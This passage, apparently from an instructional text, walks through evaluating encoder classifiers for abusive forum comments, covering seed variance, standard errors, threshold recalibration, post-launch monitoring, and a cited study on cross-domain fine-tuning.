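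The company then fine-tunes three encoders on the news comments, using five seeds and the same amount of tuning for each. Its moderators can handle a classifier that flags 5% of harmless comments, so the relevant score is the share of abusive comments it catches at that rate.

| Encoder | Accuracy, news comments | Abuse caught, forum | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 52% | 4 points |
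| B | 93.1% | 64% | 3 points |
| C | 92.5% | 61% | 6 points |

Encoder A is better on news comments but worse on the forum, where it catches 12 percentage points less of the abuse than B. Variation between seeds gives that difference a standard error of about 2 points. The small sample adds more uncertainty, since each encoder's percentage is based on only 150 abusive comments and has a standard error of about 4 points. Together they make the standard error of the difference about 6 points at most, and probably less because both encoders classify the same comments. The company can therefore be fairly confident that B is better than A on the forum. It can't tell whether B or C is better, so it could reasonably choose the faster one.

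The company should run the same test on a prompted generative model. If the model caught 67% of the abuse at the same false alarm rate, its 3-point lead over B would be too small to trust, and B would be cheaper at high volume. If it caught 85%, the company would have to decide whether catching more abuse was worth the extra cost.

The company also needs to check the threshold, and it picks one fine-tuned copy of B to do this because each copy has its own scale of scores. A threshold of 0.80 flags 5% of harmless news comments, but on the forum it flags 66 of 600 harmless comments, or 11%. Raising the threshold to 0.91 reduces this to 30, or 5%. On the held-out half of the sample, the classifier then flags 33 of 600 harmless comments and catches 93 of 150 abusive ones, so the company can expect to catch about 62% of abuse with a false alarm rate of 5.5%.

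After launch, the classifier should flag about 17% of reported comments. If that share rises to 25%, there may be more abuse or more false alarms, and the company can find out which only by labeling new comments. It should label a random sample every month that includes comments the classifier did not flag, because abuse the classifier missed won't be among the flagged ones.

If accuracy falls, the company can fine-tune again with the forum labels, and could also try continued pretraining on unlabelled forum comments. It should not use the new labels alone if the classifier still has to screen news comments. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, adapted a multilingual BERT classifier to a new dataset with up to 500 examples. Its performance on the original dataset fell by 3.2 to 4.1 points when they trained it on old and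 new data together, and by 4 to 9 times as much when they used only the new data.
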